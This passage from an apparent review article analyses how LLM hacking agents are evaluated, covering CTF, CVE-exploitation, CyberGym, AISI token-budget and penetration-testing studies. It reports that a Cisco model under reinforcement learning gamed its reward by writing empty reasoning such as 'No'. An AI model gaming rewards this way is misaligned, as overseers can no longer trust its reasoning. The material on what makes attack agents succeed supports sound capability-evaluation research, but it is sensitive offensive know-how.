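Ji and colleagues' CTFKnow results suggested to them that models struggle to match knowledge to a scenario. They then built CTFAgent, an agent that does some of this matching for the model. Its database consists of the nearly 2,000 knowledge points they had extracted from write-ups. When the agent opens a challenge's code, the software searches the database for similar code and adds the two closest knowledge points to the model's input. When the agent proposes a line of attack, the software searches again for entries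 about that kind of attack.

CTFAgent also has better tools than earlier agents. It can exchange messages with a remote server line by line, gets advice on using common programs, and has a better decompiler, which turns compiled software back into readable code. With GPT-4-Turbo and one attempt per challenge, it solved 73 of the 100 challenges in Intercode-CTF, while the collection's original agent solved 39. To see what each change contributed, the researchers also ran CTFAgent without the database and without the improved tools.

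| Solved, of 100 | Original tools | Improved tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieved knowledge | 39 | 59 |
| With retrieved knowledge | 61 | 73 |

With retrieved knowledge, the agent solved 22 more challenges using the original tools and 14 more using the improved ones. How much missing knowledge hurts performance therefore depends on what else the agent has. Retrieved knowledge and improved tools together let the agent solve 34 more challenges, fewer than 42, the sum of their separate effects, so either change alone was probably enough for some challenges.

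The gain of 14 is the better measure of the database's effect, because only the database changed. The gain of 39 involves a different agent, which solved nothing after its fourth round of interaction, while CTFAgent solved some challenges after more than 20 rounds.

Most of the 14 came late in the process. With the improved tools, CTFAgent identified the right vulnerability in 76 challenges without the database and in 82 with it, a gain of only six, so the database apparently helped more with carrying out an attack than with recognising which attack to try. But its entries include example inputs, so part of the gain is open to the same objection as the templates. The benefit also varied by subject: CTFAgent solved 11 of the 19 cryptography challenges with the database, up from 6 without it, but solved 30 of the 33 miscellaneous challenges either way.

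On the harder NYU CTF collection, CTFAgent solved 18 of 200 challenges and the earlier agent solved 8. Without the improved tools, CTFAgent also solved only 8, so retrieved knowledge alone appears not to have helped there. Without the database, it solved 13, though the paper also gives this result as 7.5%, which would be 15. These numbers are small, but they suggest that on difficult challenges, extra knowledge helps an agent only if it also has working tools.

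Supplied knowledge can also mislead the model, as Ji and colleagues saw when the search returned entries that didn't fit the challenge. The gain of 14 already includes the harm from these entries, so a more accurate search might have produced a larger gain.

Some of the remaining failures had little to do with missing knowledge. The researchers gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the same database and the 27 challenges that GPT-4-Turbo had failed. It solved 11 of them, although GPT-4-Turbo might also have solved a few on a second attempt.

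### GPT-4 with and without CVE descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment, the best known of this kind. It tested agents on 15 real flaws that were already public but that system owners might not yet have fixed. Fourteen came from the CVE list and one from an academic paper. Given the published descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without them, it exploited one (7%).

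GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models exploited none of the vulnerabilities, even with the descriptions. The lack of improvement does not mean they already knew the facts. Fang and colleagues noticed that these models seemed to be much worse at using tools.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4 exploited nine of them when given descriptions, so it can't have relied on remembered attacks for most of its successes. But the agent had web search, and Fang and colleagues don't describe switching it off for the runs without descriptions, so the agent may still have had another source of information about the flaws in those runs.

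GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% without the descriptions, but not knowing where the flaw was may explain only part of that fall. Fang and colleagues conclude that discovering a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. Yet GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases without the descriptions, and it exploited only one of those five. If identification had been the only obstacle, one might expect it to have exploited about four. The description may also have told it how the flaw worked, which it needed for the attack.

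The evidence for this is weak because the researchers counted a flaw as identified if the agent recognised it in any of five attempts, so the agent may have had only one real chance to exploit each flaw. Even with the description, single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. At that rate, an agent with one chance at each of five flaws would exploit one or none about a third of the time.

A CVE description also identifies the type of attack to try, such as cross-site request forgery, so the agent doesn't have to choose one. Without a description, GPT-4 typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. Some of the 80-point difference therefore comes from poor choices of attack, which a better planner could have avoided without any more facts.

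### Four levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison across a series of levels that differ in how much the agent gets to read. The test has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all originally found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs. The agent must produce an input that crashes the version of the program from before the fix but not the fixed version.

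| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code before the fix |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw (half have 24 words or fewer) |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of the crash that a working input caused, with function names and line numbers |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix itself and the corrected source code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the documentation for a public version of the test, confirms the Level 1 figure. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that supplying the crash record and the fix raised the rate much further.

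Of the 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-4.1 solved 5 at Level 0 and 8 at Level 1, so the description raised its rate from 3.5% to 5.6%. On the older vulnerabilities, the rate rose from about 3.5% to 9.7%. Perhaps a description helps more when it triggers recall of training data, in which case part of the gain from supplied knowledge is recall. But with so few solves, the difference between old and new vulnerabilities could be chance.

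More information didn't always make the work easier. At Level 1, GPT-4.1 ran about 30 simple file searches per task. The crash record cut that to 22, presumably because it named the functions to look at. At Level 3, with a fix and a second copy of the source code to read, the number rose to 27, and more of the searches failed.

Level 1 also tells the agent which flaw earns credit, so the change in score from Level 0 reflects more than the missing facts. A program with hundreds of thousands of lines may contain several flaws, and the agent gets credit only for the one that the fix removed. An agent at Level 0 that finds a different flaw, still present after the fix, scores nothing, although many people would consider that the greater achievement. Agents do find other flaws when they aren't given descriptions. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran agents this way on current versions of 431 projects,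 and GPT-5 found 22 flaws that nobody had reported.

A supplied description can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote CyberGym's descriptions from the messages programmers attached to their fixes, while OSS-Fuzz supplied the crashes separately. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, compared the materials for all 1,507 tasks and judged 338 (22.4%) inconsistent. In 110 tasks, the description and the fix both concerned a different defect from the one that caused the recorded crash. At Level 2 of such a task, an agent would receive a description of one flaw and a crash record for another, and might do worse by trusting this information than by ignoring it.

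Scores on this test have risen sharply since the original paper, in which the best agents solved about 20% of tasks at Level 1. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security vendor depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. It also says that companies still mostly publish Level 1 results. A model that scores 90% at Level 1 can gain at most ten points from a crash record or a fix, so testing it at the top two levels would add little information. A Level 0 score would be more informative because it would show how much of the 90% depended on the description.

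### What counts as a fact

Identifiers, descriptions, hints and templates all put words into a model's input, but they leave it with different amounts of work.

| Help | What the model learns | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which catalogue entry applies | Recall what the entry says, then plan and carry out the attack |
| Description | What is wrong, and often roughly where | Find the code and work out how to trigger the flaw |
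| Hint | What to look at or try next | Carry out that step and choose the ones after it |
| Template | An input that works on this flaw or a similar one | Adapt it to the target |

An identifier hardly counts as supplied knowledge, because it helps only a model that has stored the entry or can look it up. A higher score with the identifier mainly shows that the model had knowledge it failed to retrieve without it.

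Hints are the easiest to misclassify. In the example of the accountant's login, "event 4624 means a successful login" is a fact, while "check the company's records of its relay service" is a hint. The hint adds almost nothing to the agent's knowledge of security, but it supplies a decision that a good investigator would have had to make alone. If an agent improves after a hint like that, it probably lacked judgement rather than knowledge.

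Evaluators disagree about the rest. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats CyberGym's Level 1 as the most realistic and objects that Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang, Shi and colleagues defend Level 3 by arguing that real attackers study published fixes to attack systems that haven't installed them. Both positions are reasonable, but for different kinds of attack. A published fix is ordinary information for someone attacking an out-of-date system, but it gives the answer away to someone looking for unknown flaws.

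A workable rule is to ask whether anyone could have had the information before somebody solved the task. Manuals and network diagrams pass this test, but a template fails it, as does CyberGym's crash record, which exists only because a working input had already crashed the program. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which adapts CyberGym's levels to attacks on websites and networks, supplies both kinds of information. Its network tasks provide the network's layout, which a company's own staff would have. Its website tasks provide the addresses of the vulnerable pages and then the type of each flaw, which somebody could know only after finding the flaws.

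An evaluator can give an agent a whole manual in one run and only the relevant page in another, then compare the scores to measure how much the agent gains from being told which fact matters. A run with an equally long but irrelevant document would show how much the score changes because the agent had more to read or another try.

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks unaided, 33 with an irrelevant document, 45 with a manual, 50 with the right page of the manual and 75 with a template. Supplying the missing facts therefore adds about 12 tasks over the irrelevant document, pointing the agent to the right page adds 5, and the template adds another 25. An evaluator who ran only the first and last conditions would attribute the whole 45-task gain to missing knowledge. Each run has to include all 100 tasks, unlike the gap-filling test with CSEBenchmark, which repeated only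 the failures.

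## What changes when the same model may reason more?

Rather than supplying facts, an evaluator can change how much a model may think before it answers. The model's weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stay the same. If it solves more tasks when allowed to think more, the evaluator might attribute the improvement to reasoning. Researchers have developed this idea most fully for exam questions. The experiments on hacking agents instead vary the total budget for both thinking and acting.

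### A fast answer and a slow one

Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, take their terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking in humans. They did not design their method for cyber tasks. They assume that a model first retrieves an answer from memory and then adjusts it by reasoning, so they put each question to the model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking it to reason step by step. The accuracy of the fast answers, $A_{\text{fast}}$, is their measure of knowledge, and the contribution of reasoning is

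$$\delta = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}}.$$

A $\delta$ of zero could mean that reasoning changed nothing, or that it corrected as many answers as it spoiled. To tell these apart, let $r_c$ be the share of wrong fast answers that reasoning corrects, and $r_o$ the share of right ones that it spoils, which the researchers call overthinking. Then

$$\delta = r_c\,(1-A_{\text{fast}}) - r_o\,A_{\text{fast}}.$$

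For example, Qwen 7B answered 678 of every 1,000 questions correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, it corrected about 118 of the 322 it had missed but got about 77 of the original 678 wrong, so its accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

The researchers tested 15 openly available models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and sorted its subjects into 13 domains. On average, reasoning raised scores by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. They argue that a model usually gets a history question wrong because it lacks a fact, which reasoning can't supply. Computer security is grouped with electrical engineering in the "engineering" domain, so it has no separate figure. Scores in that domain fell by an average of 0.2 points, with individual models ranging from a loss of 6.9 to a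 gain of 9.4.

Larger models had much higher fast scores but gained only slightly more from reasoning. Between Llama 1B and Llama 70B, fast accuracy rose from 35.1% to 81.1%, while $\delta$ rose only from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The paper's abstract accordingly says that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, though its conclusion says the reverse. Within reasoning, the overthinking rate changed most, falling from 52.6% to 7.2%, while the correction rate rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%.

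$\delta$ depends on how many of a model's fast answers are wrong as well as on how well it reasons, so it isn't a score for reasoning ability. Llama 8B gained 5.4 points from reasoning, four times as much as Llama 70B, but it also had twice as many wrong answers to correct. The two models corrected about the same share of their errors, and Llama 70B changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. If Llama 70B had started from Llama 8B's fast accuracy of 60.3% and still made both kinds of change at its own rates, it would have gained 10.8 points.

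The correction rate is also hard to interpret, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses again at random will correct about a quarter of its wrong answers. Llama 1B's rate of 29.4% is barely higher than that.

A comparison of two models with 32 billion weights each is more convincing. QwQ 32B, which its developer trained to reason at length, scored slightly lower than Qwen 32B on fast answers (77.7% against 79.5%) but corrected a larger share of its errors (54.6% against 33.9%). Since the fast scores are so close, better reasoning plausibly explains the difference in corrections.

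Even so, comparing fast and slow answers doesn't fully separate knowledge from reasoning. A model can do some simple inference before it writes the first word of a fast answer, and the thinking that precedes a slow answer also helps it recall stored facts. Yang, Gao and Wu offer some evidence for their division from inside the models. In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, activity under the two prompts was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the upper ones, which they take to mean that knowledge sits low in the network and reasoning high. But the lower layers may have behaved alike only because both prompts contained the same question.

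### Two ways of improving a security model

The nearest equivalent in security comes from Cisco. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a small model that writes out its reasoning before every answer. Its predecessor, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, answers directly. Both started from the same base model, which Cisco had trained on 8 billion tokens of security text.

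Cisco trained the new model in two stages. In the first, the model learned from about two million examples with written-out reasoning, over a quarter of them about security. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks and a program rewarded correct answers. Cisco also tested the model after only the first stage. The first five tests below mainly measure knowledge, and the other five require some analysis.

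| Test | Instruct model | Reasoning model, after first stage | Reasoning model, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench multiple choice | 65.0 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU, security part | 77.0 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| CyberMetric | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| SecBench | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| SecEval | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| CTI-RCM (type of weakness behind a CVE) | 70.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| CWE-Prediction (the same, with newer records) | 61.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
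| CTIBench-VSP (severity of a flaw) | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| CTIBench-ATE (attack techniques in a report) | 35.8 | 39.4 | 49.1 |
| CTI-Reasoning (questions that need several steps) | 36.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |

The final reasoning model beat its predecessor by an average of one point on the knowledge tests and nearly seven on the others. This pattern resembles the difference between history and mathematics in the MMLU results, and we would expect it if reasoning were responsible for the gains.

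However, the two models have different weights. The new training examples covered CVEs, attack techniques and types of weakness, so they may have taught the model facts that the analysis tests require. The middle column also suggests that writing out reasoning does not by itself explain the gain on CTI-RCM, because the model already did this after the first stage, yet scored slightly lower than its predecessor. The whole gain on that test came from reinforcement learning, which included security tasks. In the same stage, the score on CTI-Reasoning, the test that most clearly needs several steps, fell by 2.9 points, although that is only about six of its 200 questions and could be chance.

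Yang, Li and colleagues also found that during the reinforcement learning, an early version of the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning. It might write only "No" as its reasoning for every prompt. They had to add a penalty to stop this. So for at least some of the training tasks, the model could get the right answer without writing out useful steps.

In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) instead added security training without relying on long reasoning. They collected vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques, detection rules and official guidance, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook chapters, questions and explanations. They trained Qwen models on this material, then on general and security conversations. For the tests, they switched off thinking mode in any model that had one.

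The 8-billion-weight model's average score across 13 measures rose from 48.6% to 61.7%, and the 32-billion-weight model's rose from 54.6% to 63.2%. Some of the largest gains came on the kinds of task that had also improved with Cisco's reasoning model. The smaller model improved from 9.4% to 57.3% on a newer test of identifying attack techniques, and from 53.5% to 73.9% on CTI-RCM, close to the 75.3% that Cisco's model scored by reasoning before it answered.

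CTI-RCM therefore seems to test reasoning less than its description suggests. A model also has to know the catalogue of weakness types well to pick the right entry. Qwen3-8B scored 54.2% on CTI-RCM in Cisco's own test, where Cisco treated it as a reasoning model, and 53.5% in a test by Ovadia and colleagues with thinking disabled. The two groups used different procedures, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but there is no sign in them that thinking helped much, whereas security training added 20 points.

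The training may have taught the model more than facts. The 9.4% score may be so low partly because the model misunderstood what kind of answer the test required, and the rewritten texts included explanations that could have taught it patterns of analysis. Contamination is another possibility, because the training and test material came from the same public catalogues. The researchers removed the CVE records used in CTI-RCM and any text sharing 13 consecutive words with a test, but they acknowledge that some paraphrases could have remained.

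### When step-by-step prompts change the guesses

The *MiST* experiments include one comparison that holds the weights fixed. In PrimeVul, a model is given a vulnerable function and its repaired version and must classify each as vulnerable or not. It scores only if it gets both right. Ovadia and colleagues asked for a direct yes or no in one condition and step-by-step reasoning in the other.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
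|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 16% |
| MiST-8B, before the last training stage | 14% | 18% |
| MiST-32B, before the last training stage | 10% | 17% |

It is tempting to say that reasoning multiplied Qwen3-8B's score by six. But flipping a coin for each function would score 25%, and every figure in the table is lower. A model can fall below chance by calling nearly everything vulnerable, since it then gets the repaired versions wrong. If a model calls a share $p$ of functions vulnerable without being able to tell the two versions apart, it gets both right with probability

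$$p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.98$ this is 2%, and at $p = 0.85$ it is about 13%. Qwen3-8B's entire gain from the step-by-step prompt could have come just from answering "vulnerable" a little less often. The rates of false alarms and missed flaws would show whether that happened.

### Larger budgets for hacking agents

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests of models released up to November 2025, in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

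The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds three points, adding three more requires raising the budget to 40 million. Runs at AISI's limit cost only about $10 on average, but evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. Recent models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, which tended to level off early. An evaluator who keeps a small limit will therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones and make progress look slower than it is.

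*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the bar for this was low. A model needed to gain only one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. With five runs of each challenge, two successes in that range out of 355 runs would be enough.

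Newer models solved more of the challenges and solved them more reliably, especially the hard ones. They also used fewer output tokens on the challenges they could solve. Because these models have different weights, the newer ones may have known more as well as reasoned better.

AISI also ran five models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three models were still completing more steps as they approached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off, and so did Mythos Preview, the newest. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI had earlier found that an older version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Interpreting a flat curve therefore requires knowing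 the score at which it flattens, though even that score doesn't show whether a model like Sonnet 4.5 lacked a fact or failed to plan.

By May 2026 the shorter tasks had become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human experts' time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. To keep these estimates comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

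Scores on the simulated networks could still rise at that point. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving the harder Zero Energy range in every completed run, so a larger budget can't raise its score there either.

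### What else the extra tokens buy

A budget of 50 million tokens covers everything the model reads and writes, so only part of it goes to reasoning. An agent typically rereads much of its history before each new command. If it rereads 100,000 tokens each time, it will reach the limit after about 500 commands. In the non-cyber part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per step whatever the total budget, so a larger budget allowed more steps but no more reasoning per step.

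With more steps, an agent can gather facts about the target that it didn't have when it started. It may scan another server after 30 million tokens and learn which software that server runs, or find out why an attack failed. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's view that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that models answered without tools, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

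A larger budget also allows more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a challenge with 10 million tokens. With 50 million, it could make five separate attempts, and if the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once 41% of the time without reasoning any better. In its cyber tests, AISI also told agents whether they had succeeded, so an agent with a wrong flag had reason to keep looking.

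McFadyen and colleagues have figures that separate these effects for other tasks, but there are no comparable figures for the cyber tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback on whether they were right, and by 25.2 points with it. TerminalBench, which tests work at the command line, is the closest of these tests to hacking. One run of 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time on it, while ten separate runs of one million tokens each produced at least one success on 72.0% of tasks, so one long run had no advantage over ten fresh starts.

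The way evaluators draw these curves hides any harm from longer reasoning. They count a run as a success from the moment it first succeeds, so the curve can never fall. In the terms of the fast-and-slow method, it shows corrections but not overthinking. This matters little in a CTF, where finding the flag ends the exercise, but it matters more in defensive work, where an analyst may correctly identify an intruder and then change her mind, with no flag to confirm her first answer.

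Finally, the extra tokens may help the model remember. In the formula from the start, suppose that more thinking changes $k$, $a$ and $b$ to $k'$, $a'$ and $b'$. The score then changes by

$$k(a'-a) + (1-k)(b'-b) + (k'-k)(a'-b').$$

The first two terms measure how much better the model uses the facts it could already recall and how much better it copes without the rest. The third measures extra recall. Model B from the earlier example, with $k = 0.4$, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.15$, would gain 5.5 points if thinking let it recall the key fact in another tenth of the tasks. It would gain the same amount if its recall didn't change but its success rate with the fact rose from 70% to about 84%, so we can't tell from the two scores alone which happened.

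A cleaner experiment would remove these other benefits. For the accountant's login, an evaluator could give the model the complete log, the meaning of the event codes and the records of the company's relay service, forbid further commands, and accept only one answer about whether there is an intruder. If the model still did better with 16,000 tokens of thinking than with 1,000 over many such cases, reasoning would be the most likely explanation.

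## How can planning and choice be tested on their own?

An agent that has the facts it needs and plenty of tokens to think with can still choose badly. While attacking a system, it has to pick a weakness to try, notice when an approach isn't working, and keep track of what it has found. The failure of a run rarely shows by itself which of these went wrong. Some researchers therefore test single decisions on their own, and others read the records of failed runs to find the bad decisions.

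### A test that stops at the decision

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a penetration test into six stages. In the first, standard scanning tools collect information about the target. The model then has to search for weaknesses that may affect the target, discard those that don't apply, rank the rest in the order to try them, write an exploit for a given weakness, and repair exploits that won't run. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 web systems, which experts reconstructed from real security incidents.

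When a stage is scored separately, the model starts from the experts' answer to the previous stage instead of its own. For example, a model that overlooked half of the weaknesses still gets the experts' complete list to filter.

One of the 12 systems has an administrator account with a weak password. An attacker who logs in as the administrator can take over the server by uploading a file. If an agent fails to break in, it may have overlooked the password, wrongly discarded it, tried the upload before logging in, or written an exploit that didn't work. In the ranking stage, the model already has the right list of weaknesses and doesn't have to run anything, so it can fail only by ranking them badly. GPT-4o failed this way because it judged each weakness separately and missed that the login had to come first.

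Experts and models both give every weakness a priority from 0 to 4. The ranking score is

$$P_A = \rho_A \times J_A,$$

where $\rho_A$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of priorities. $J_A$ compares the weaknesses that each side put at the top, dividing the number in both top groups by the number in either. In the table, the scores for searching and filtering also measure overlap with the experts' lists, and the last column is the share of exploits that had the intended effect.

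| Model | Searching | Filtering | Ranking | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
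| Claude 3.7 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

None of these models is newer than August 2025. Their average ranking score is about the same as the 0.245 from sorting the weaknesses by severity score without considering the target.

A model that scores 0.25 may still have chosen well more than a quarter of the time. On one system, the experts gave three weaknesses top priority, and Qwen-Plus gave top priority to only one of them. The rest of its ranking matched theirs almost perfectly ($\rho_A = 0.976$), but the overlap of one in three cut its score to 0.325. An agent tries one weakness at a time, and the experts rated the one Qwen-Plus preferred as highly as any other. The share of cases in which a model's first choice is in the experts' top group would be a better measure of its judgement.

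The ranking stage also requires some knowledge. Each weakness comes with a description, the conditions for using it and a sample attack, so the model doesn't have to remember the particular flaw, but it has to know what an attacker gains from each kind of flaw and what the server's replies mean. Familiarity with a flaw may also help. Seven of the nine models ranked better on tasks about flaws published before their knowledge cutoff than on the remaining tasks, and the nine models averaged 0.45 on the first group and 0.31 on the second. (Both are above the overall average of 0.25, so the researchers presumably calculated them differently.) But the remaining tasks include flaws without a CVE identifier, which may be harder to rank.

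Yang and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average ranking score from 0.25 to 0.31. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 each gained at least 0.20, while the other six models barely changed or got slightly worse. Telling the models the right aim for each step, such as "log in as administrator", raised the average to 0.50. This is a hint rather than a fact about security. The models evidently had trouble working out what to aim for, but even when given the aim, they often disagreed with the experts.

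### Handing an agent the experts' choices

The researchers then had GPT-4o go through all the stages in order, feeding its output from each stage into the next. They repeated this with some of GPT-4o's answers replaced by the experts', and ran each version three times on each of the 12 systems.

| Stages with the experts' answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Searching | 50% |
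| Searching and filtering | 53% |
| Searching, filtering and ranking | 67% |

The experts' ranking raises the success rate by 14 percentage points, which is only five more successes in 36 runs and could be due to chance. Their list of weaknesses adds 19 points, so missing information limited GPT-4o at least as much as poor choices did. The paper's other counts don't quite match these percentages. For example, the paper reports that the last version succeeded in all three runs on seven systems and in one or two runs on the other five, which makes at least 26 successes, or 72%.

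GPT-4o still failed in about a third of its runs when every choice was made for it, because it couldn't produce a working exploit. This stage is also hard to measure fairly, because the researchers limited Claude 3.7's answers to 1,024 tokens while most of the other models could write as much as their developers allowed. Claude's single-line commands ran without syntax errors 90% of the time, but its longer Python scripts did so only 50% of the time, perhaps because the limit cut some of them off.

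### Sorting failures by what would fix them

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for bad decisions in the records of complete attacks. Four of them also worked on PentestEval, so the two studies aren't independent. The team ran five existing agents on XBOW's 104 web challenges, on 13 practice machines, and on GOAD, a simulated company network with five computers to take over. Two researchers read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each agent.

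They sorted the failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the agent has the right idea but lacks a tool, a fact or the correct command. In a Type B failure, it uses its tools successfully but then loses track of what to do next.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
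| B | Committed to one approach too soon | 16% |
| B | Kept exploring and never moved on to attacking | 12% |
| B | Completed single steps but didn't connect them | 12% |

The two types don't correspond to knowledge and reasoning, since most Type A failures involve tools and commands. *MazeRunner* (2026) uses finer categories that separate failing to find information from writing code that doesn't work. It also has a category for agents that give up on a promising approach too early, which is the opposite of committing to one too soon.

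If the division is right, better tools and documentation should fix Type A failures and leave Type B failures in place. When the researchers gave PentestGPT, one of the five agents, the documentation it lacked, the share of XBOW challenges it solved rose from 27% to 38%. That fixed only about 15% of its failures, whereas Deng and colleagues write that 68% of failures on XBOW resolve with improved tooling. At that rate, PentestGPT would have solved about 77% of the challenges. Documentation is only part of tooling, and an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next, which a label based on the first mistake can't predict.

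The researchers also built an agent of their own, PentestGPT v2, and added its parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 as the model.

| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD computers, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

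Tools and reference material helped most on the short XBOW challenges and not at all on GOAD, where an attack takes many connected steps. This fits the division between knowledge and reasoning, but GOAD has only five computers, so a small benefit would not show up in the results. The researchers added the planner only after the tools, so the table doesn't show how much it would help by itself.

The planner decides whether to continue with an approach by estimating how difficult it is:

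$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S).$$

Here $H$ is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 across the available approaches. $E$ is the strength of the evidence, $C$ is the share of the model's context already used, and $S$ is the success rate so far. The agent attacks if $D$ is below 0.3 and gathers more information if $D$ is above 0.6. In between, the model decides. If $D$ stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the approach. A confirmed flaw close to the goal might have $H = 0.1$, $E = 0.8$, $C = 0.2$ and $S = 0.5$, which gives $D = 0.23$, so the agent would attack.

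PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 approaches per practice machine and changed course after about 5 steps, compared with 3.2 approaches and about 12 steps for the original PentestGPT. These counts describe an agent's choices more directly than a solve rate does, but changing course more often is better only if the abandoned approaches were wrong.

Deng and colleagues also state that difficulty estimates cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27%. They give these rates only in their introduction, without the underlying counts, so the ablation in the table is better evidence.

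Two examples from Deng and colleagues show how a lack of knowledge can look like bad planning. On one machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password and never considered another way in. PentestGPT v2 got in using a quirk of the PHP programming language. Its planner told it to look for alternatives, but its reference material also supplied a page about the quirk. On another machine, PentestGPT v2 correctly suspected an undocumented game protocol, failed three times to exploit it, and gave up, as its planner was designed to do. They count this failure as a limit of planning, but an agent that knew the protocol might have succeeded with the same planner.

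### Agents that named the right technique

*Watching Agents Work*, by Koyalwar of the security tools company ProjectDiscovery, audits newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The agents attacked 54 websites without source code or hints. The final set also had 54 failures, and Koyalwar read the log of each one.

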